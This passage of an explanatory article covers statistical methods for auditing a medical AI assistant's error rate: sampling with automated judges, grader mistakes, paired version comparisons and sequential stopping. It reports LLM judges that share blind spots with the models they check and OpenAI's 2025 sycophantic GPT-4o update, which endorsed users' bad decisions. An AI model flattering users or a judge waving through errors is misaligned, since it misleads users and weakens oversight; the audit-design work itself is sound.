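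Proportional allocation is safer but helps little with rare errors. It saves only 9% in the running example, the same as PPI++, because both methods use the judge's verdicts in essentially the same way. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found a similar overlap in human ratings of model outputs. After they had divided the outputs into ten groups by automatic score, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups. Unequal allocation sometimes helped more, but it backfired when human judgements varied among outputs with confident scores.

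A graded score can help more than a yes-or-no flag. In *importance sampling*, the auditor gives answers with higher scores a greater chance of selection, then weights each selected answer by the inverse of that chance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined this with stratification to estimate the error rate of an image classifier that misread 0.99% of handwritten digits. With 100 labels, the combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, and the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. A digit classifier's uncertainty is probably a much better guide to its mistakes than an automated judge's score is to errors in a fluent medical answer.

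Kim's calculations suggest smaller gains from uneven allocation, of up to 12.9%, but they assume that experts' grades vary equally in each group and only the judge's predictive power differs. When errors are rare, grades vary about 30 times as much among flagged answers as among unflagged ones, so oversampling flagged answers can bring larger gains.

### Why physicians must also read unflagged answers

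An auditor who sends physicians only the flagged answers can learn how often the judge's flags are correct, but not how many errors it missed. Suppose the judge grades all two million of the month's approved answers and flags 49,600. Physicians read every flagged answer, which costs almost $2.5 million, and find 10,000 errors. The error rate is therefore at least 0.5%. Without further evidence, the other 1,950,400 answers could all be sound or all be wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 98%.

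Choi and colleagues derive these limits for any partly reviewed set of answers by assuming first that every unread answer is right and then that every one is wrong. A random sample can narrow the range considerably. If physicians also read 299 randomly chosen unflagged answers and found no errors, they could rule out an error rate above 1% in that group with 95% confidence. The upper limit on the overall error rate would then be about 1.5%, although they would be unlikely to find no errors at the running example's true error rate for unflagged answers.

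The judge's past performance can't replace this sample. If it caught half the errors in a benchmark, the auditor might double the 10,000 errors found and report an error rate of 1%. But if it catches only a tenth of the errors in current traffic, the true rate is 5%.

### Judges that share the proxy's blind spots

A judge may miss a much larger share of errors in an audit than it did in earlier tests, because every audited answer has already passed the proxy. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors before the proxy filters its answers. The proxy rejects 60 of them, and the judge would catch 50 of those but only 10 of the other 40. The judge's sensitivity is then 60% on all errors but 25% on the approved ones. At 25% sensitivity, the saving from oversampling in the running example would fall to 14%.

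Such overlap is likely when the judge and the proxy are similar language models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text containing errors that GPT models routinely miss. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, so replacing one leading model with another may not remove the overlap.

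Judges can also favour the same superficial qualities as users. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an automated judge gave them an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2 a score of 2,490. Elo scores rate competitors by their head-to-head results.

Shared blind spots reduce the number of physician reviews the judge saves, but they don't bias the stratified estimate, because physicians still read a random sample of unflagged answers. The estimate becomes biased if the auditor skips that sample or assumes the judge's sensitivity is the same as in an earlier test.

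This may be too pessimistic, because checking an answer can be easier than writing one. For example, a judge with a drug reference can check a dose that the assistant produced from memory. Dorner and colleagues accept that their limit of two doesn't hold when judging is substantially easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit rises to four.

Giving a judge the source to check an answer against can matter more than using a stronger model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges given only a system's output with judges also given the source. On one benchmark, the best judge without the source had a *balanced accuracy* of 0.587, and the worst judge with it had 0.775. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong outputs flagged and the share of sound outputs passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

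A balanced accuracy of 0.775 could mean a sensitivity of 77.5% and a false-alarm rate of 22.5%, as in the fourth row of the table of judges above. Such a judge would be wrong far more often than an assistant with a 1% error rate, so the limit of two would still apply to correcting its average. It would be useful mainly for choosing which answers physicians should read. A source document may not be enough for a judge to detect omissions, because the judge also has to know what a competent physician would have added.

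### Bounds on judge error and reliable intervals

Recent methods try to get more from a few expert labels by limiting the judge's possible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the expert-labelled answers to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. They then find the assistant's failure rate, and the judge's error rates within those ranges, that best fit all the labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods. A stratified version reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when expert labels were scarce.

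The ranges bias the estimate if they exclude the judge's true error rates. When 1% of answers contain errors, a small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity. PPI++ avoids this risk because it doesn't assume values for the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods were usually also more powerful than their own test, which relies on those rates, especially when the judge was poor.

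Analysing a judge's grades without a correction can be misleading even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no grades, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce false positive conclusions about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Prediction-powered tests kept the rate close to 5% when experts graded a random sample.

Arawjo also tested confidence intervals on fewer than 100 items. *Bootstrap* intervals, which resample the observed grades many times to estimate their uncertainty, were usually too narrow, so Arawjo advises against them. For a single yes-or-no rate, the Wilson interval did best in the simulations. Arawjo suggests at least 30 expert labels for each condition, but 30 is far too few for rare errors. At a 1% error rate, a random sample of 30 answers has a 74% chance of containing no errors, in which case the auditor can't estimate the judge's correlation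 with the experts.

Using the same expert labels to fit a predictor and then to correct its estimates can make confidence intervals too narrow. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations of this reuse in which a tenth of the items had labels, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. An auditor should therefore finish adjusting the judge's instructions before the audit begins, using answers that won't be in the audit.

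Using a pilot to choose the split carries a similar risk. When Liu and colleagues used early labels to decide where to collect more, and moderated the resulting allocation, their estimates improved for 17 of 19 question-answering systems. But when they combined the early labels with the later ones, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Treating related answers as independent causes a larger problem. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) analysed frames from the same broadcasts this way, and its 95% intervals contained the truth in only 25% to 54% of simulations. Accounting for which frames shared a broadcast raised this to between 93% and 95%, except in one setting with only a few labelled broadcasts, where it was 88%. An auditor who has the judge grade whole conversations should therefore count conversations, not answers, when calculating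 how certain the result is.

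## Detecting a difference between two versions of an assistant

Suppose an update raises an assistant's thumbs-up rate, and the developer wants to know whether it also made consequential errors more common. If the error rate rose from 1.0% to 1.5%, users of the medical assistant would receive 10,000 more wrong answers a month. Physicians who never made grading mistakes would have to read about 15,500 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, or 9,400 if both versions answered the same questions. Physicians who made grading mistakes at the running example's rates would have to read about 69,000.

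### Separate samples from each version

The simplest design draws a random sample of n answers from each version. The variance of the difference between the two observed error rates is the sum of their separate variances. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to count as statistically significant, plus 0.842 to allow for bad luck. Solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

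For a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%, the calculation runs:

- 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985 ≈ 0.0247
- 7.85 × 0.0247 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 7,750 answers from each version, or about $775,000 in all

The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test, which can also detect an improvement. A one-sided test uses 1.645 and needs about a fifth fewer reviews.

### The same questions for both versions

An auditor can save reviews by giving both versions the same random sample of users' questions. Some questions are hard for any version, and comparing answers to the same question removes that source of variation. Suppose that half of the old version's errors survive the update:

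| | New version wrong | New version right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version wrong | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Old version right | 1.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Total | 1.5% | 98.5% | 100% |

The usual test for such data is *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains that only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show whether their error rates are equal. If the update made no difference, each version should be wrong on about half of these questions. Here the new version is wrong on twice as many of them as the old one.

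*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits the sample-size formula for this test to Connor (1987). If d is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the difference between the error rates, the number of pairs is:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

With d at 1.5% and δ at 0.5%, this gives about 4,700 pairs, which cost $470,000 to grade. On average, only the new version would be wrong on 47 of them, and only the old version on about 24.

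The saving depends on how many errors the versions share. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the share of disagreeing pairs, from the difference between the two rates up to the share expected if the errors are unrelated. In this example, the limits are 0.5% and 2.47%:

| Old errors that survive the update | Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed |
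|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 1,570 |
| Half | 1.5% | 4,700 |
| No more than chance would produce | 2.47% | 7,750 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports that pairing reduced the required sample by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models. The corresponding factor in the middle row of the table here is 1.65.

Some disagreements arise only because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared models on a set of maths problems and found that this randomness typically contributed more than twice as much to the standard error as the choice of questions did. Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise, which is cheap when a program checks the answers, but here each extra answer costs another $50 to review.

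The auditor also has to decide how to handle questions on which only one version's answer passes the proxy. Suppose the proxy approves 90% of the old version's answers and 95% of the new version's. If 10% of the newly approved answers are wrong and the other approved answers still have an error rate of 1%, the overall error rate among approved answers rises to about 1.5%. An auditor who kept only the questions on which the proxy approved both answers would see no change. It is safer to keep every question and count, for each version, the wrong answers that the proxy approved.

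If the developer wants to show that the update did not raise the error rate by more than half a percentage point, the auditor needs a paired non-inferiority test, because a non-significant difference isn't enough. If both versions are wrong 1% of the time and share half of their errors, a one-sided test needs about 3,700 pairs, according to a formula in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a dental study protocol.

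### Why grading mistakes multiply the pairs by seven

If physicians catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct answers, the paired design needs about 34,600 pairs instead of 4,700. Grading them would cost almost $3.5 million. This assumes that physicians' mistakes on the two answers in a pair are independent.

Missed errors and false alarms shrink the difference the auditor is looking for. Physicians flag 2.68% of the old version's answers and 3.02% of the new version's, so a true difference of 0.5 percentage points becomes 0.34. Grading mistakes also create disagreements that have nothing to do with the update:

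| Pair of answers | Share of pairs | Chance that physicians flag exactly one | Disagreements, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.0% | 3.9% | 3.84% |
| One wrong | 1.5% | 69.2% | 1.04% |
| Both wrong | 0.5% | 42.0% | 0.21% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.09% |

The number of pairs needed is roughly proportional to d ÷ δ², where d is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the difference to be detected. The rise in d multiplies the number by 3.4 and the smaller δ multiplies it by 2.2, for a total increase of about 7.4 times. Three-quarters of the disagreements are now false alarms on pairs in which both answers are right, so pairing saves very little compared with two separate samples, which would need about 37,600 answers each.

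Having two more physicians check each flagged answer, as in the two-step design described earlier, helps here as well. The audit then needs about 10,400 pairs, which takes about 22,000 reviews and costs $1.1 million, again assuming that physicians' mistakes are independent.

To compare two versions, the auditor doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate, which is a large advantage over measuring a single version. The difference between the flagged shares is (p₂ − p₁) × (s − f), so false alarms cancel on average if the versions have equal error rates. Contested answers also cancel if both versions give them equally often.

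This comparison works only if physicians grade both versions equally well. If their sensitivity fell from 70% on the old version to 52% on the new one, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task, the share of answers they flagged would rise by only 0.07 percentage points, even though errors had become 50% more common.

### What side-by-side grading can recover and bias

One physician can read both answers to a question together. This saves time because the physician reads the user's message and looks up the relevant guidance only once. The physician can also see what to check when the answers conflict, for example on a dose.

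Side-by-side grading could also make false alarms cancel out within pairs. A physician who wrongly believes that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy will probably flag both versions for recommending it. If physicians who wrongly flag one of two sound answers also flag the second one 50% of the time, the audit needs about 21,800 pairs instead of 34,600. If they always flagged both, it would need about 8,500.

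However, a physician who reads the answers together can end up judging one by the standard of the other. If the new version writes longer answers, the old one may seem to omit things it didn't need to include. Suppose this raises the false-alarm rate to 2.5% for the old version and leaves it at 2% for the new one. Physicians would flag 3.18% of the old answers and 3.02% of the new, so the new version would appear better even though it is worse. Physicians may also overlook an error that both answers contain, because the agreement makes it look like settled advice.

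Asking only which answer is better makes the result even harder to interpret. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) reports 1,315 side-by-side comparisons between the company's medical assistant and its competitors. In 67% of them, physicians called the answer they preferred "nearly the same" or a "bit better". In the rest, a preference could reflect accuracy, length or style. The physicians typed the questions into each product themselves, so they presumably knew which company's answer they were reading.

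An auditor can reduce these problems by hiding the version names, randomising the order of the answers, and requiring a separate verdict on each answer before any comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also uses a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model. If physicians kept finding a difference between two sets of answers from the old version, something would be wrong with the grading or the statistics. A null test can't reveal a bias towards longer answers, though, because both sets would have the same style.

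The null test is worth running because evaluators often understate their uncertainty. The same work cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half as large as it should be, a test designed to have a 5% risk of a false positive has a risk of about 33%.

### Four medical tools that NOHARM could not separate

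Wu and colleagues ran their NOHARM benchmark of specialist consultations on four AI tools that look up medical sources before answering. They found no statistically significant differences among the tools in the share of cases with potential for severe harm. They paired the tools' results on each case and adjusted for making six pairwise comparisons.

The lowest rate was 2.9%. The benchmark's 1,100 items carry only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones, so the 95% interval for that rate runs from roughly 1% to between 6.5% and 8%. The worst language model's rate of 24.6% and the 37% rate of a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing are both well above this interval.

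The benchmark can't exclude large differences among the four tools, so a hospital can't conclude from it that they are equally safe. If two tools each had a true error rate near 2.9% and shared half of their errors, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points in each direction. Detecting a doubling, from 2.9% to 5.8%, would take about 540 unrelated cases. With this benchmark's data, researchers would detect such a doubling only about 26% to 37% of the time, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

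Companies nevertheless drew rankings from the benchmark. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announced first place and the lowest severe-error rate of any system tested. Doximity also announced first place, on what it called the study's "real-world clinical sample". Neither announcement mentions that the differences in severe errors among the four tools were not significant. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that the head of OpenEvidence, a third company, contested Doximity's score and objected to "re-tests". Wu and colleagues state that one developer asked for a manual test to be repeated because its system was being updated, and that they published both results. Repeating tests on request favours whoever asks, but publishing both results lets readers see how much the score changed.

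### Too few preventable deaths to rank hospitals

The British government once planned to rank English hospitals by having experts review 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, pointed out that earlier reviews had judged about 5% of deaths preventable. Reviewers would therefore find about 100 preventable deaths among about 160 hospitals, an average of less than one each. Even if all the hospitals were equally safe and reviewers made no mistakes, about half would, by chance, have no preventable deaths in their sample and about 20 would have two or more.

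The ranking would have been unreliable even if reviewers had been given only suspicious cases. Abel and Lyratzopoulos imagined an algorithm that selected deaths of which half were preventable. With 13 reviews per hospital, chance alone would still make the worst hospitals appear to have 5.5 times as many preventable deaths as the best. A developer who divided 2,000 reviews among many versions or many medical topics would face the same problem.

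They also note that it is easier to distinguish a hospital from the national average than from another hospital. With perfect graders, an auditor who compares a new version with a fixed error rate of 1.0% needs about 3,500 reviews to detect a rate of 1.5%, compared with 15,500 across two separate samples. With realistic graders, however, an auditor who uses a fixed standard again needs to know the false-alarm rate.

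Their other objection is to yes-or-no verdicts. If reviewers count a death as preventable only when better care had more than a 50% chance of preventing it, they count none of 100 deaths that each had a 20% chance, although better care would have prevented about 20. Similarly, an update that raised the chance of harm from 20% to 40% in 100 doubtful answers would leave the error count unchanged. Physicians' probability ratings could reveal this shift. Overcautious ratings distort an estimate of a single error rate, but they cancel out in a comparison if both versions receive them equally.

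Abel and Lyratzopoulos still thought that case reviews could help hospitals improve and could supply a national benchmark. The 2,000 reviews can't be used to rank hospitals, but pooling them gives a reasonably precise national rate, apart from reviewers' mistakes.

### Detecting a fall in harm in general practice

An auditor can plan a comparison around the number of errors reviewers will find. In *Can we quantify harm in general practice records?*, de Wet, Johnson and colleagues (2013) simulated 864 ways of reviewing family doctors' records, with 1,000 artificial data sets for each. In every design, a clinician reviewed the same patients' records at the start and end of a year, covering the previous three months each time.

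| Aim | Incidents of harm needed | Record reviews at 20 incidents per 100 patients a year | Record reviews at 2 incidents per 100 patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the rate to within 25% of its value | about 100 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Detect a fall of 50% | 75–100 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Detect a fall of 20% | 500–600 | 12,000 | 120,000 |

(The paper's abstract reverses the figures for the two falls.) A single practice that reviewed 200 records twice had only a 27% chance of detecting that harm had halved, even at the highest rate.

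The formula for separate samples gives similar numbers. To detect a fall in an assistant's error rate from 1.0% to 0.5%, perfect graders would need about 4,700 answers per version, with about 70 errors across both versions. Detecting a fall from 1.0% to 0.8% would take about 35,000 answers per version, with about 630 errors across both, and would cost $3.5 million. Developers often make many small improvements, and an audit of ordinary size can't confirm each one separately.

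Counting events that the update couldn't have prevented makes detection harder, as false alarms do. de Wet and colleagues cite a study of children's hospital records that found 107 harmful drug events, 24 of them preventable. Halving the preventable events would reduce the total by only 11%. They also discuss a review of 2,341 admissions to ten US hospitals that found no significant fall in harm over six years. In their view, either harm hadn't fallen or the sample was too small to detect the fall.

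### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic. The update had done well in automated tests and a user trial, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off after trying it in hands-on sessions that staff called "vibe checks". OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

OpenAI's testers were concerned about the model's tone and style but did not explicitly report sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users in the trial.

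Two days after completing the release, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

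A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured the same approval more precisely. A rate estimate covers only the faults someone has decided to count, but an expert can notice a fault that nobody has defined. Experts can also describe how an answer goes wrong, which helps developers find the cause.

A few testers can reliably find only common faults this way. If a fault appears in 20% of conversations, a tester who has 20 conversations will almost certainly see it. If it appears in 1%, the tester has only an 18% chance of seeing it, and may not recognise it. Testers can also raise false alarms, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the rate. Experts may have felt that earlier updates that caused no harm were slightly off too, so this episode alone can't show how often such a warning should stop a launch.

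A vague warning can still justify a short delay to define the fault and test for it. Suppose the testers had traced their unease to the new version endorsing users' bad decisions more often, and that the true rate had risen from 5% to 20% (both figures are invented). Perfect graders would have needed only about 73 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of confirming the increase. At $50 per review, those 146 reviews would have cost about $7,300.

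## Planning an audit on a fixed budget and reading its report

Suppose the developer of the medical assistant gives an auditor $50,000, which buys 1,000 physician reviews. The smallest error rate those reviews can detect ranges from 0.3% to 4.2%, depending on how the auditor uses them.

### What 1,000 reviews can detect

In the table below, a design detects an error rate if it has an 80% chance of reporting a problem at that rate and at most a 5% chance of reporting one when the assistant makes no errors. The table also assumes, as in the running example, that physicians catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of ordinary sound answers.

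| Design | Live answers read | Smallest error rate detected |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, false-alarm rate measured on 500 known-correct answers | 500 | 4.2% |
| One grader, false-alarm rate known exactly | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Majority of three graders | 333 | 1.5% |
| One grader, two more for flagged answers | 950 | 0.6% |
| The same, with 0.5% of correct answers contested and that share known | 940 | 1.0% |
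| The same, with the contested share known only to be 0.5% or less | 940 | 1.4% |
| One grader, then a $500 evidence check that settles each flag | 820 | 0.3% |

Confirming flags works well because few false alarms get confirmed. With a flawless assistant, 950 answers produce an average of 0.75 confirmed flags, and three or more occur only 4% of the time. The auditor therefore reports a problem when there are three or more confirmed flags. For an 80% chance of reaching three, the expected number of confirmed flags has to be about 4.3, which corresponds to an error rate of 0.6%.

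The table's contested answers are correct ones that 60% of physicians would wrongly flag. If they make up exactly 0.5% of correct answers, a flawless assistant produces about three confirmed flags, so the auditor needs seven to conclude that the assistant makes errors. If the auditor knows only that the share is no higher than 0.5%, seven is still the safe threshold. But there may then be no contested answers adding to the count, so the error rate has to be 1.4% for an 80% chance of detection.

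An auditor needs some upper limit on the contested share to interpret the result, because a flawless assistant with 1.8% of its answers contested would produce as many confirmed flags as one with a 1.4% error rate and no contested answers. Checking flags against published evidence avoids this problem, but only where the evidence is clear enough to settle them.

The physicians' sensitivity matters just as much. If they catch 30% of errors instead of 70%, the two-step design detects 2.4% instead of 0.6%.

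On the same budget, showing that errors are rare is harder than detecting them. If the true error rate is 1%, the two-step audit has an 80% chance of certifying that the rate is below about 2.5%, but a smaller chance of certifying that it is below 2%.

### Paying for a pilot and for checks on the graders

The 0.6% figure assumes that the auditor already knows how well the physicians grade. Finding out uses some of the reviews. One reasonable split is:

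| Use | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: two physicians each read 35 answers | 70 | $3,500 |
| 50 planted errors, ten of which also go to two confirming physicians | 70 | $3,500 |
| 50 known-correct controls, 30 of which also go to two confirming physicians | 110 | $5,500 |
| First reading of live answers | 714 | $35,700 |
| Confirmation of about 18 flagged live answers | 36 | $1,800 |

These checks take a quarter of the budget and raise the smallest detectable error rate from 0.6% to 0.8%.

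The pilot tests the instructions and shows how much each review costs, which the auditor needs to know before choosing a sample size. If reviews take 25 minutes instead of 20, the budget covers only 800. Because 35 answers will usually contain no errors, the auditor should add a few erroneous answers from past complaints to see where the physicians disagree. The auditor should leave all the pilot answers out of the final count.

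The planted errors give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, and the controls can reveal only a serious problem with false alarms. If every physician had a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 2%, a flawless assistant would collect three confirmed flags about 68% of the time. The 110 control readings would contain 5.5 false alarms on average instead of 2.2, a difference that might prompt the auditor to investigate but is too small to support a precise correction. The 30 controls in the confirmation pile also help keep the second opinions independent.

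### Reading the answers in monthly batches

Few organisations can spare physicians for 1,000 reviews at once. Gondara and colleagues divided the British Columbia registry's 1,506 reviews into twelve monthly batches of about 125, then pooled them at the end of the year. At that pace, the 1,000 reviews that $50,000 buys would take eight months.

One batch of 125 reviews can detect only a high error rate. With two-step grading, the reviews cover just under 120 answers and can detect error rates of about 4% or more. With one grader per answer, the minimum is about 6%. Even if physicians never made mistakes, finding no errors in 125 answers would rule out only rates above 2.4%.

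Checking the results more often also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the auditor raises an alarm after any month with a confirmed flag, a flawless assistant has a 9% chance of triggering one in a single month and a 53% chance of triggering at least one in eight months.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments and test for a difference at the 5% level each time:

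| Number of looks | Chance of a false conclusion | Stricter level needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The last column gives a *group-sequential limit*, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. Pocock applied it to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks. At the last look, the difference in tumour response was significant at the usual 5% level but not at the group-sequential limit of 1.6%, so he called it interesting but inconclusive.

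Pocock's limit is equally strict at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming limit is very strict at first and close to the usual threshold at the end, so it costs little if the audit runs to completion. In one set of simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look under this limit increased the maximum sample by between 0.4% and 3.8%, depending on the permitted reasons for stopping. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, advises researchers to set such limits in the protocol. (It gives 19% as the risk for five looks, which is Pocock's figure for ten.)

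An auditor who counts confirmed flags can often avoid these corrections. If the rule is three confirmed flags in 950 answers, the auditor can stop at the third, because later answers can't remove it. The risk of a false conclusion stays at 4% however often the auditor checks the count. If the true error rate is 2%, the third flag comes after about 220 answers on average, which costs roughly $12,000. But the auditor shouldn't report three divided by the number of answers read as the rate of confirmed flags. If the audit always continues to the third flag, that figure is about 50% too high on average, because the audit stops just after a flag.

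*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies the same principle to deciding whether an updated model is better than the old one. The test stops once every possible result for the remaining questions would lead to the same decision. On updates that made the model worse, stopping early avoided up to 71% of the planned queries.

### Stopping at any time with a confidence sequence

A *confidence sequence* lets the auditor check the results after every review and stop at any point. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of confidence intervals that are all valid simultaneously. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned sample size, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever missing it.

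One way to build a confidence sequence is to keep a running score against each possible error rate. Suppose physicians make no mistakes, and the auditor wants to rule out an error rate of 1% or more but expects the true rate to be about 0.2%. The score starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

- a sound answer multiplies it by 0.998 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.008
- a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 0.2

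If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.99 × 1.00808 + 0.01 × 0.2), so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore rule out 1% as soon as the score reaches 20.

| Errors found | Reviews needed with the running score | Reviews needed with a plan fixed in advance |
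|---|---|---|
| 0 | 373 | 299 |
| 1 | 574 | 473 |
| 2 | 775 | 628 |

A flexible plan needs between a fifth and a quarter more reviews than the fixed plan, but it lets an auditor who finds an unexpected error continue reviewing. Continuing after such an error would invalidate the fixed plan.

Other confidence sequences can need far more reviews or far fewer. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, measured the share of wrong species labels among 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to within 2 percentage points. An ordinary fixed-size interval needed 1,481 expert reviews, an older confidence sequence needed a median of 4,021, and their method needed 603. They could direct experts to particular species and camera stations because the wrong labels were strongly clustered. An auditor would find it harder to prioritise most AI answers in this way. On two of their other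 datasets, the fixed-size interval needed fewer reviews than their method.

An automated judge can also help choose which answers humans review. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. An interval that wide is precise enough for a preference rate but of little use for telling a 1% error rate from 2%.

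### When the assistant changes during the audit

An eight-month audit may cover several versions of the same assistant. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes a model name in DeepSeek's programming interface that stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. At that pace, about four releases would fall within eight months. Changes to a provider's standing instructions, safety filters or search tools can also alter the answers, even when the model stays the same. Of the providers the paper assessed, seven had both a chatbot and a programming interface, and none of those seven disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running.

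Pooling answers from before and after a change to the assistant can give an error rate that neither version had. If an update halfway through the audit raised the rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, the pooled estimate would be about 1%, and the audit would be unlikely to detect the change. With about 475 answers from each version and two-step grading, the rate would have to rise from 0.5% to roughly 4% for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

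The simplest solution is to save all 950 answers in the first week and have physicians read them in random order over the following months. The result describes one version of the assistant, although the developer may have replaced it by the time the report appears. Random order keeps a gradual change in the physicians' strictness from looking like a change in the assistant.

If the auditor wants to monitor the live assistant instead, they should record the date and the most specific version label available for every answer, and decide beforehand which changes end one audit and begin another. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that providers disclose any change to components such as filters, standing instructions and search tools, and re-evaluate the system when its capabilities or refusals change substantially.

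An auditor may be able to reuse grades of the old version. Chen and Li show that testing the new version on the same questions can double the number of pairs for a given budget, because only the new answers need grading. Under their conditions, choosing the old version for its high score on those questions doesn't increase the risk of approving a worse update. One condition is that the developer commits to a method for making the update before seeing the scores. But their method treats the scores as correct. If physicians have become stricter since they graded the old answers, the new version will look worse than it is, so the auditor should have them regrade a sample of the old answers.

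### Questions to ask about an audit report

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| What counted as an error? | Only an average quality score, or no mention of omissions |
| Where did the answers come from? | Invented or selected questions, with a rate presented as the risk to ordinary users |
| How many unrelated answers did experts read? | Several versions of one question counted separately |
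| How many errors did they find, and what is the interval? | "No errors found" without an upper limit |
| How many errors do the graders miss, and how often do they raise false alarms? | Only a kappa or a percentage of agreement |
| Who settled disagreements, and with what evidence? | Final verdicts without the original ones |
| What margin did the auditor set beforehand? | "No significant difference" presented as equal safety |
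| How often did the auditor look at the results, and why did the audit stop? | An unexplained sample size or an unplanned extension |
| Which version did the auditor test, and when? | Only a brand name |

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a guideline for studies of health advice from chatbots, covers some of the same points. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of nutrition advice, follows CHART and reports model identifiers, query dates and how the researchers determined the sample size.

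Many published evaluations would do badly on the first question. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded language models' health answers. Only 12 assessed the potential for harm, and five didn't define the qualities they graded. The most common format was a five-point scale, on which an average of 4.6 could mean that every answer is slightly imperfect or that one in ten is dangerous.

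At least 47 of the 71 studies also used small panels of five or fewer graders, and 22 of those used only one or two. A small panel can still produce a good audit if the auditor measures the graders' accuracy, but one unusually strict or careless grader can change the result. Yang and colleagues found that subjective judgement was the limitation researchers reported most often.

### Three chatbots and psychological support

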